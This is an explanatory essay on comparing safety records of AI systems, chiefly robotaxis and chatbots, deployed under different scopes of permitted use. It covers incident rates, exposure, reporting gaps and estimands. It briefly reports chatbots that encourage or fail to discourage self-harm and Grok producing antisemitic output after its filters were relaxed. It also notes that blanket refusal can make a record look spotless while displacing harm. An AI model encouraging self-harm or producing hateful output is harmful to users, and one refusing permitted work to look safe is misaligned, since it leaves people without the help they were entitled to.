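# Comparing safety records of AI systems deployed under different scopes of permitted use

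## What a safety record measures and how permitted use shapes it

An AI system's safety record consists of the incidents attributed to it over some period, along with how much it was used and under what conditions. Regulators, insurers, buyers and journalists compare these records to judge whether one product is safer than another, or safer than a person doing the same work. The products they compare rarely do the same job. A driverless taxi may serve a few cities, while a driver-assistance feature works wherever its owner turns it on. A chatbot may answer only the patients of a single clinic, or anyone with a phone. A system's scope of permitted use is the range of tasks, users, places and conditions it is allowed to operate in, and much of what appears in its safety record results from that scope.

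### Incidents, exposure and rates

An incident is an event of a defined kind and severity that involves an AI system and causes harm or nearly does. Databases differ on whether to count events that nearly cause harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which describes a news-based tracker, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that plausibly could. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), explains that this crowd-sourced collection, built mostly on press reports, also includes "near harm" events, such as Uber test cars running red lights. Under the OECD's definitions, a car that runs a light and hits nobody is a hazard.

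Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an incident to occur. The usual unit is miles for a car and perhaps conversations or weeks of use for a chatbot, and the choice of unit matters. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate. Epidemiologists calculate rates the same way. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate*, a teaching page, divides new cases of a disease by the total time that people spent under observation and still at risk. The "at risk" condition also applies to AI. A conversation about recipes gives a chatbot almost no opportunity to mishandle a suicidal user, so counting it as exposure to that harm makes the rate misleadingly low.

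Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, is a clear example. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, the cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles.

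The figures for chatbots are much less certain. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used these conversations as the measure of exposure and counted an incident when the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. By their estimates, incidents rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

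Nobody observed those conversations directly. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, applied OpenAI's figures for how often successive ChatGPT models responded badly, and extrapolated the result to all chatbots by share of web traffic. OpenAI measured those responses on conversations it described as challenging, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The direction of change is somewhat more certain than the levels. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated their uncertainty, 59% of the weight fell on "more exposure, less harm per exposure", 10% on a worsening trend, and the rest on no clear verdict.

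### Three reasons for one doubled count

Most published figures are raw counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 against 233 for 2024, with no measure of how much more AI people were using. Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate such a count into the same three factors:

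recorded incidents ≈ exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

The relation is approximate because records also contain duplicates and false entries. If a fleet of cars had 20 crashes on record one year and 40 the next, any one of the three factors could have doubled.

| | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | Share recorded | Actual crashes | Recorded crashes |
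|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 4 | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Second year, more driving | 20 million | 4 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Second year, worse driving | 10 million | 8 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Second year, fuller reporting | 10 million | 4 | 100% | 40 | 40 |

If reported crashes doubled only because a larger share of them was reported, there were no additional crashes. If they doubled because the cars drove more, twice as many people had a crash, but a passenger's risk per mile stayed the same. Only worse driving gives a reason to think the cars, or the conditions they drive in, became more dangerous.

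Abraham and colleagues compared incidents involving autonomous vehicles with the miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024. Monthly incident counts stayed flat, while incidents per million miles trended downward. They infer that growing deployment kept the count from falling. The evidence for a decline in the rate is weak (p = 0.274), since a slope at least this large would appear by chance about 27% of the time if there were no real trend.

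A change in the harm rate is easiest to see when it happens fast. In July 2025 xAI updated Grok, the chatbot embedded in the social network X, and relaxed its safety filters. According to Stanford HAI, users were soon sharing antisemitic output and praise for Hitler. Grok's audience can hardly have multiplied in so short a time, so the harm rate must have risen, although the outrage surely also raised the share of bad outputs that people recorded.

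The share of incidents that gets recorded is the hardest factor to estimate. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues compared the press-based AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports. The database never showed more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state's files showed as many as 22, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Public attention raises the recorded share. TIME attributes part of the recent rise in database entries to increased media coverage. The share can also fall, because a failure that has become routine stops being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes both effects and suggests that underreporting heavily dominates. The share also depends on disclosure, so a company that admits its failures can look worse than one that hides them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue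 of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, which makes companies with mature disclosure programmes more visible in it.

The self-harm estimates allow a rough calculation of all three factors: exposure, the rate of poor responses, and recording. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Exposure tripled and the rate of poor responses fell to a little over half its earlier level, which together would raise the count about 1.7 times. The remaining factor of 3.6 must come from changes in recording. But six of the 12 entries for 2025 were safety tests or composite stories, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its whole user base. Counting only entries about individual people (2 in 2024 and 6 in 2025) lowers the recording factor to 1.8. The counts are too small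 to make either number reliable. Still, the database alone would suggest that safety got much worse in 2025, although the best available estimate is that the average at-risk conversation went better than in 2024.

### How scope reaches the record

A system's exposure is rarely all of one kind. An analyst can divide it into strata, each covering one kind of task, user or environment, such as freeway miles or conversations with teenagers, and compare rates within each stratum. The mix of use is the share of exposure in each stratum, and the overall rate is the average of the stratum rates weighted by those shares.

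Suppose a driving system crashes 4 times per million miles on city streets and once per million on freeways. An operator that does 80% of its miles in the city has an overall rate of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 crashes per million miles. An operator running identical software with 20% of its miles in the city has a rate of 1.6, less than half as high, solely because of its routes. Differences in routes can also reverse a ranking, so that the system with the lower overall rate has the higher rate on every type of road (Simpson's paradox).

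Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this problem in California's disengagement reports, which record how often a test car's automation gave up control or a safety driver took over. Developers choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a company that tests on hard streets will log more disengagements than a rival with equally good software on easy ones. The figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking developers, although journalists and companies have long been tempted to use them that way.

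The scope of permitted use determines which tasks a system performs. Engineers call a driving system's scope its operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. One feature may handle freeway traffic jams and another a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Their crash risks differ because a car in a traffic jam has little chance of a high-speed collision. Likewise, a voice assistant used mostly to set timers gets few requests from people in crisis, while a companion chatbot encourages them to talk because it is built for personal conversation.

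Permitted use also affects who uses a system. Mengesha and colleagues put Character.AI, the largest platform for chatbots with invented personas, at 45 million monthly users in 2025, compared with roughly 850 million weekly users for ChatGPT by that December. But persona platforms are popular with teenagers, and most of the high-profile suicides in which families or reporters have alleged a chatbot's involvement are of teenagers. A rate averaged over all chatbot users therefore gives little information about teenagers.

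A single company's safety record can vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. If Waymo had operated only in San Francisco, its overall figure would have been 35%. Differences between each city's human drivers, as well as chance, may explain some of the variation, but the overall figure depends on where the cars drove.

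The scope of permitted use also determines whether a person supervises the system. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout. At Level 4, it does all the driving without human supervision, but only within set conditions.

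A Level 2 crash record therefore measures the system and the driver together. An alert driver catches the software's mistakes before they become crashes, which makes the software look safer than it is. But supervision can also fail. IIHS points out that its monotony leads to attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Readers cannot tell from the record alone which effect was larger. The same problem arises with a medical chatbot whose answers a nurse checks before patients see them.

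Finally, permitted use affects how thoroughly failures are recorded. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes. A crash involving an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) can be reportable for property damage alone, but one involving a Level 2 system must include a death, an air bag deployment, a trip to hospital for treatment, or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Ownership widens this gap because most Level 2 cars belong to private individuals, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. An automated driving system, by contrast, typically records and transmits a good deal of data about its crashes.

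Reporting duties are even patchier outside driving, and they also depend on the scope of permitted use. The EU's AI Act provides for serious-incident reports from providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, and from providers of general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of frontier developers. They apply only to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and impose no duty to publish. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. Two products built on the same model could therefore face different reporting duties because their makers sell them for different uses.

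### Permitted use and actual use

Some limits on scope are technical. An operator can program a driverless taxi to refuse any trip outside its service area, so its record will include hardly any miles driven elsewhere. A usage policy, such as chatbot terms that exclude children or medical questions, is a weaker limit because it holds only as far as the company enforces it. Laws also limit scope by requiring a permit before a company tests cars on public roads, or regulatory approval before it markets a product as a treatment. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder.

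In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. Around 72% of that group had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. A general-purpose chatbot's record will therefore contain medical incidents even if its maker did not intend medical use, and a comparison that defines scope by stated purpose will misclassify them.

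The SAE levels have the same limitation. They describe the role that a system's design assigns to the driver, so a person who stops watching the road is still, in SAE's terms, the driver. The crash record of a Level 2 system can therefore include crashes in which the driver was not supervising it as the design requires. NHTSA's crash data include a field for whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain at the time, which would help an analyst separate permitted from actual use, but it is one of three fields that companies may ask the agency to keep confidential.

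## Deciding what the comparison should show

Two safety records can rank the same products in opposite orders, depending on what the reader wants to know. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate the estimand, and advise choosing it before looking at any data. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, complain that medical researchers often start from a vague question and get a precise answer that is little help with any decision. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for the related error of replacing a hard question with one whose answer is easier to compute.

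Because incident counts are easy to get, people are tempted to use them as safety rankings. TechRound, summarising an analysis by the news site Cybernews, reports that the AI Incident Database's entries for 2025 named ChatGPT in 35 cases and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. Those numbers show how often each chatbot is named in reports, but a safety ranking would need to show how likely each one is to harm its user.

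### Four questions for one pair of records

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers routine health questions but passes every question about drug doses to a pharmacist. A rival chatbot, open to the public, answers every question itself.

| | Routine questions | Harmful answers | Dose questions | Harmful answers | Overall rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic chatbot | 60,000 | 60 | 40,000 (pharmacist answers) | 80 | 1.4 |
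| Public chatbot | 90,000 | 45 | 10,000 | 150 | 1.95 |

A health regulator may want to know how much harm each product causes per use in its present form. This is all harmful answers divided by all questions received, which gives 1.4 per 1,000 for the clinic and 1.95 for its rival. Both sides need the same definition of a harmful answer, equally complete recording and the same unit of exposure. Adjusting for the mix of questions or removing the pharmacist would be a mistake for this purpose, because both are part of what the clinic's patients get.

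An engineer choosing between the two underlying systems has a different question: which one is safer at the same work? The quantity is the gap between the systems' own error rates on each kind of question, averaged over one mix of questions that applies to both:

same-work difference = Σ (common share of stratum) × (system A's rate in stratum − system B's rate in stratum)

This comparison must use the same mix of questions for both systems and exclude answers given by a human. It can therefore include only the types of question that both systems' software has answered. That leaves the routine questions, since the clinic's software has no record on doses. On routine questions, the clinic's system gives 1 harmful answer per 1,000 and the public one gives 0.5. On this evidence, the clinic's software is worse, although its product as a whole is safer.

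The same problem arises with robotaxis. Waymo claims its cars have far fewer serious crashes than the average human driver, but David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative pointed out that nobody yet knew how a robotaxi trip compared with an equivalent trip driven by a person (Fortune, 2026). IIHS has since come closer to an answer by comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities.

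The clinic's managers, who pay the pharmacist, may ask how much harm the hand-off prevents. The answer is the harm to everyone who brings a question to the clinic's chatbot without the rule, minus the harm to the same people with it. Suppose a test shows that, without the rule, the clinic's software gives 20 harmful answers per 1,000 dose questions. Over 40,000 questions, that is 800 harmful answers, compared with 80 from the pharmacist, so the rule prevents 720. The estimate requires the same software and comparable users with and without the rule, ideally through random assignment. A rival product can't substitute for the unrestricted version. Using the public chatbot's rate of 15 per 1,000 dose questions, for example, would have given 520.

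Finally, an investor may ask what would happen under a different scope, for instance if the clinic sold its chatbot to the public without the pharmacist. The overall rate would be the average of the stratum rates under the new rules, weighted by the new mix of use. With the public chatbot's mix, that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 harmful answers per 1,000, about twice the clinic's present rate of 1.4, so the present rate can't serve as the estimate. The calculation needs a rate for every kind of work in the target use, including work the product has never done, and those missing rates are hard to supply.

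From this one table, the clinic could truthfully claim 28% fewer harmful answers per question, and its rival could truthfully claim half the error rate on routine questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem in experiments, where researchers who have not fixed their estimand in advance can switch between several effects after seeing the results, which makes false positives more likely.

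### Restrictions, refusals and hand-offs

Hernán and colleagues describe a treatment strategy in which patients start the drug semaglutide, adjust the dose by set rules and stop if they have serious side effects. A patient who stops because of those side effects has followed the strategy, while one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. The paper deals only with medicine, but the same distinction applies to AI. A chatbot designed to send dose questions to a pharmacist is working as intended when it does so. The safety record of the clinic's product therefore includes the pharmacist's answers, both the correct ones and the 80 errors.

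Crashes that happen under remote control belong in the safety record of Tesla's robotaxis, because remote help is part of the service Tesla runs. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in Austin in July 2025. The safety monitor on board asked for help, and a remote operator took over the car, sped up, drove over the kerb and hit a metal fence. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third crash of this kind, in which the car hit a tree stump. Federal rules also limit a company's ability to keep a crash out of its record by handing over control at the last second. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of it.

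A comparison of the software alone has to separate out the human's contribution. Excluding the hand-offs would bias the comparison, because software tends to hand over when the task gets hard, so the remaining cases are easier than average. Hernán and colleagues warn of a similar bias in trials that analyse only the patients who kept to the protocol. Analysts can instead put bounds on how the software would have performed alone. If a car crashed 10 times in a million miles and its safety driver took over 30 times, the software alone would have crashed between 10 and 40 times, provided the driver caused none of the 10 crashes. Replaying each takeover in simulation can narrow the range. Outsiders cannot calculate such a range for Tesla's robotaxis because, as Electrek noted in its coverage of an earlier crash, they have no data on how often the safety monitors prevent crashes.

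A chatbot that refused every request could have a spotless record, so a same-work comparison cannot treat refusal as success. Analysts can limit the comparison to requests that both systems answered, although those are probably easier than the rest, or they can report refusal rates next to harm rates. When the question is harm per use of the product in its present form, refused requests still count toward exposure. A refusal can also be an incident itself. In their self-harm estimate, Mengesha and colleagues count conversations in which the chatbot fails to discourage self-harm, which would presumably include a bare refusal to discuss the subject.

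### Prohibited use that happens anyway

Of the 346 database entries for 2025 in the Cybernews analysis, 132 concerned fraud. Few AI companies, if any, permit fraud, so excluding prohibited use would remove more than a third of the entries.

Any estimate of the harm a product causes in its present form should include prohibited use, since a rule that users can easily break is a weakness of that product. The estimate has to count both the incidents and the exposure from prohibited use, preferably as a separate stratum. For example, a chatbot for adults only might have 100 incidents in a million adult conversations and 50 incidents in 100,000 conversations with children who got past the age check. The full rate is 136 incidents per million conversations. A company that left out the children's incidents but kept their conversations would report 91 per million. A critic who counted all the incidents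 but only the permitted conversations would get 150.

A comparison of two systems doing the same work should exclude prohibited use from both records, unless both systems received the same forbidden requests and the aim is to learn which one resists misuse better.

The value of a restriction depends heavily on how much prohibited use still occurs. Hernán and colleagues separate the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect if everybody had followed it. For an age limit, the corresponding quantities are the effect of having the rule, even though some children evade it, and the effect if every child obeyed. A legislator deciding whether to require age checks needs the first estimate. Prohibited use also gives some direct evidence about what would happen under a wider scope, although children who lie about their age are unlikely to be typical of those who would start using the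 system if the limit were removed.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest kind of incident to express as a rate. Attackers hide their activity and most failed attacks go unreported, so the exposure data is missing. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

People refused by one product may take their request elsewhere. Suppose the public chatbot in the example starts refusing all 10,000 dose questions, which removes the 150 harmful answers from its record. Of the refused users, 6,000 ask another chatbot, which harms 20 per 1,000. Another 3,000 ask a pharmacist, at 2 per 1,000, and the remaining 1,000 guess, at 50 per 1,000. The total is now 120 + 6 + 50 = 176 cases of harm, 26 more than before the chatbot began refusing.

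The displaced cases belong in any estimate of the restriction's value or the effect of a different scope, because both concern what happens to people, not only within one product. They do not belong in the chatbot's own incident rate, because the 120 harmful answers are already in the other chatbot's record and anyone adding the two records would count them twice. They also don't show which system is safer at the same work.

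Displacement can also work in a product's favour. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must consider net harm, which is AI-related harm minus the harm avoided by displacing other causes. A robotaxi company's count includes its crashes, but nobody records the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

A company's logs rarely show where refused users went. An experiment could find out by applying the refusal to a random half of users and surveying everyone afterwards. Without such an experiment, an analyst can still report the best and worst cases. If none of the 10,000 refused users came to harm elsewhere, the refusal prevented 150 harmful outcomes. If all of them guessed instead, and guessing leads to 50 harmful outcomes per 1,000 users, the refusal caused 350 additional ones. The safety record alone therefore can't show whether the refusal reduced or increased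 harm.

### Two tools for fixing the question

Mengesha and colleagues offer a fill-in question called SORT: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S stands for the subjects (who or what is at risk), O for the opportunity that exposes them to harm, R for the risk event to count, and T for the timeframe. For driverless cars at SAE Levels 3 to 5, they asked how many incidents with injury or property damage occurred per million miles on US public roads in each calendar year. The rate was about 9.4 in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025.

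A safety claim can fail because one part of it is undefined. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that Tesla's AI chief made on an earnings call. The subjects and the miles are clear enough, but the risk event is a "notable" incident, and nobody can check the count of zero without a definition of "notable".

SORT descends from PICO, a template for clinical questions (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome). SORT has no slot for a comparison because its designers built it to track one kind of harm over time. To compare two products, an analyst must fill it in twice and check that the answers match. Hernán and colleagues consider PICO a useful first pass that contains too little information to define a causal effect, and this criticism applies even more strongly to SORT. SORT is suited to questions about harm per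 use of a product as it currently exists. It can also handle a same-work comparison if both completed templates describe the same narrow stratum, but it has no slot for the hypothetical condition in questions about the value of a restriction or the effects of a different scope.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect operational data to a claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and then works out what evidence would support it. The contract guards against five mismatches:

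- Construct: the event in the data does not represent the ability in the claim.
- Exposure: the opportunity for incidents is undefined or differs between the two sides.
- Domain: the claim reaches beyond the places, users and conditions in the data.
- Capture: the two sides detect, classify or release incidents differently.
- Governance: whoever controls the data or the choice of comparator has an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot check the work.

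The governance problem has no fully satisfactory solution, because the operator usually holds the best data on exposure and failures but also has the most to gain from a flattering result. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication rather than excluding operators.

### Testing a headline

Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compares the cars with human drivers and makes a claim that both tools can test. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own safety report puts the human figure at one minor collision every 229,000 miles, four times as far. Filling in SORT for each side gives this:

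| | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Tesla robotaxis in Austin | Average US drivers, apparently of Teslas |
| Opportunity | About 800,000 miles, projected from 700,000 "paid miles" | Miles driven, with no place given |
| Risk event | Any crash that Tesla reported to NHTSA | A "minor collision" |
| Timeframe | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | None given |

No row matches. The form quickly shows the differences in place and type of event, but it leaves out a good deal. It has no prompt for who was in control of the car, although Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) notes that the service began with human safety monitors in the cars.

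Checking the comparison against the contract reveals more problems, starting with the construct. The headline is about driving skill, but the data record involvement in crashes, including one with a bus while the Tesla was standing still. Tesla later released the narratives of 17 crashes, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that most were not the fault of the automation. The exposure is also doubtful. If "paid miles" means miles with a paying passenger, the denominator leaves out empty driving, yet the two remote-operator crashes that Engadget describes happened with no passengers on board. The domain differs too, because the robotaxis drove in one city while the human figure is an average.

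Crash data were poor when Gioino wrote. Tesla had redacted every crash narrative, and it had revised its report of one July crash, first listed as property damage only, to say that a victim went to hospital. Tesla also supplied both the mileage and the human benchmark, and decided what to withhold. The ratio of Tesla's crash rate to the human rate depends heavily on the benchmark. It rises from four to almost nine with another figure Gioino gives, one crash per 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA.

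The headline therefore presents a same-work conclusion based on figures that describe a whole service, including its monitors and remote operators. The contract shows that substitution but cannot correct the ratio, since it is a conceptual proposal that, as Lin and colleagues state, supplies no metric, ranking or statistical estimator. Leaving out crashes that were not the automation's fault would lower the robotaxis' rate, and adding the crashes that monitors prevented would raise it, but the contract gives no way to weigh these adjustments against each other. Neither tool has the analyst check whether 14 crashes are enough to support a ratio.

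Comparing Tesla with the US automated vehicle industry as a whole removes at least one of the faults, because all the companies report their crashes under the same federal order. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles amount to 17.5 per million miles, about three times the 5.4 that Mengesha and colleagues estimate for all US automated vehicles in 2025. Tesla's record still looks poor on this comparison, although the fleets drove in different places and the industry's mileage is partly extrapolated.

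## Counting the same incidents on both sides

Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 25, 64 or 372 crashes in about 50 million miles, depending on how serious an event must be to count. Those counts make Waymo's crash rate 88% lower, 68% lower or 83% higher than the police-reported crash rate of human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind IIHS's 68% figure, provides the data for all three counts but uses the middle one because it comes closest to what human drivers report.

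To count incidents fairly, the analyst first defines the event and how serious it must be to count, then removes duplicates and reports outside the scope of the comparison. The analyst next applies the same reporting threshold to both sides, corrects for unreported incidents, and checks whether the result holds at other thresholds.

### The event and its severity floor

Robotaxi companies have to report some crashes that human drivers do not. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking contributed to someone else's collision. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it causes an injury or damage above a set value, which during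 the study period was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona.

The federal rules have also changed. The original order covered contact of any kind, so older reports include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Since June 2025, companies must report a crash with $1,000 of damage or less and no serious outcome only if the automated car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. They no longer have to report a driver gently bumping a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, explains that the agency wanted to filter out many such cases.

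The automated car was stationary in 429 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, so the new rule could substantially reduce the count without any change in driving. Any comparison of 2024 with 2025, including the one behind Mengesha and colleagues' estimated fall in the US incident rate, uses data from both before and after the rule change.

A comparison of driverless cars with Level 2 cars should count only the serious outcomes that companies must report for both kinds of car. It should exclude driverless crashes reported only because of a tow or minor damage.

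Teoh and colleagues count crash involvements, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, once for each car. This is correct because the human mileage includes both cars' miles. Counting such collisions once would halve their contribution to the human crash rate and make Waymo look worse by comparison.

### Duplicates and reports outside the scope

NHTSA's files for July 2021 to December 2024 held 1,692 reports of crashes involving Level 4 cars, but these covered only 977 separate incidents. Companies filed several versions of the same report, and two companies often reported the same crash. General Motors duplicated the reports of Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, and the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers duplicated Waymo's. Counting reports would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%.

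Teoh and colleagues then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They also removed two incidents with too little description to judge, which left 736. They kept crashes in which a supervisor took over at the last moment to try to avoid a collision, so that a late handover would not remove a failure of the automation from the count.

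The human and robotaxi figures need to cover the same kinds of driving. Police files usually omit crashes on private property, so the researchers also excluded them from the robotaxi count. They excluded freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years.

Two careful analysts can still reach different totals from the same federal files. Jang (2026) cleaned them for *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system) and kept 828 incidents for 2021 to 2024, an eighth more than the other total of 736. One likely reason is that Jang, who used a language model to read the crash descriptions, kept incidents whose scope those descriptions left unclear.

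Jang also found that companies code "driverless" differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise always entered a code for a remote operator. An analyst who counts only crashes coded "none" gets 456, of which 455 are Waymo's, and may present them as the record of driverless cars in general. Including the remote code raises the total to 576, 121 of them from other companies.

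That choice affects how severe the crashes appear. Teoh and colleagues judged 37% of the crashes under the remote code serious enough that a person would or might have reported them to the police, compared with 17% of those under "none". But the remote code also has a drawback, because it covers both people who steer the car from a distance and people who only advise it. Jang therefore gives the main results under both definitions.

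### A common reporting threshold

Most of the 736 crashes were very minor. Teoh and colleagues read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known branding. They could not rely on a dollar threshold for damage, because a light impact can ruin an expensive sensor and leave the car unable to drive itself.

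An air bag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. When two of the three researchers agreed on whether a crash was reportable, they accepted that answer, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and their published figure of 22% combines yes and maybe. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered yes for 25 crashes, maybe for 39 and no for 308, and the published rate counts the 64 yes and maybe cases.

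The federal reports sometimes record police involvement, which gives a rough check on these judgements. The police were involved in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes, so the ordering is sensible. Teoh and colleagues also think the check suggests their method is conservative, meaning it probably overstates the robotaxis' reportable crashes.

That second conclusion is less secure. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Applying the percentages to all three groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers judged reportable. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and a rate based on those would be 59% below the human one. But police may get involved in a minor robotaxi crash when they would ignore a similar one between two private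 cars.

A tow is a poor sign of a serious crash for fleets, although it seems more objective, because operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In Jang's full set of 2,450 incidents, which runs to 2026, only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Jang argues that damage cannot explain the difference, because the automated car is usually stationary and hit by someone else.

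Counting tows therefore makes robotaxi crashes look more severe than they were, and it can create false patterns. When any tow was enough to include a crash, the share of crashes that involved reversing was ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

Both studies also depend on descriptions written by the companies. Nearly all the descriptions Teoh and colleagues read had redactions, and some were redacted in full. Jang compared the language model's verdicts with NHTSA's coded fields and found that the model had labelled 18% of crashes with an air bag deployment as not reportable, in each case because the description didn't mention the air bag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by using the coded air bag field. Jang's model also changed its verdict in 18% of cases after wording edits that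 should not have mattered, such as changing the operator's name.

### Crashes that nobody reports

Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of crashes with injuries, were never reported to the police. Some fell below the damage threshold for reporting, and IIHS explains that drivers don't report others because they want to avoid a higher insurance premium. Companies have the opposite incentive, since failing to report under the federal order can cost them up to $27,874 per violation per day.

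The reasonable-person test counts a Waymo crash only if ordinary drivers would report a similar one, regardless of what the law requires. This excludes the kinds of crashes that are missing from the human count because drivers don't report them. The test's weakness is that three researchers have to guess how ordinary drivers behave.

The alternative is to keep the minor robotaxi crashes and add an estimate of the missing human ones, as Waymo's own studies have done:

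estimated human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share of crashes unreported)

Waymo's 372 driverless crashes amount to about 7.4 per million miles, while the police-reported rate for human drivers is 4.06. The comparison depends heavily on the share of human drivers' crashes not reported to police, which is uncertain. Telephone surveys sponsored by NHTSA estimated this share at 47% in 1981 and about 30% in 2010.

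| Share of human crashes unreported | Estimated human rate per million miles | Waymo's 7.4 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| 30% (2010 survey) | 5.8 | 28% higher |
| 47% (1981 survey) | 7.7 | 3% lower |
| 50% | 8.1 | 8% lower |

Which side looks safer depends on which survey is used. Even the bottom row is probably unfair to Waymo, because the 372 include contacts so slight that few drivers would think to mention them in a survey.

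Analysts can reduce the problem by counting only severe crashes, such as those with serious injuries or air bag deployments, which rarely go unreported, but this leaves a much smaller sample. Insurance claims are another possible source, though researchers often cannot get them or can get them only for certain places and years.

### Testing other thresholds

Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of its 372 driverless crashes were reportable. Teoh and colleagues would then have been wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they dismissed, or 45%. That seems unlikely, because police were involved in only 16% of the dismissed crashes. The finding that Waymo's cars crashed less often than people therefore seems reliable, but the 68% figure depends much more on judgement.

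The severity floor also affects how the cities compare. The rates here are crash involvements per million miles:

| | Waymo, reportable | Human, police-reported | Difference | Waymo, injury | Human, injury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
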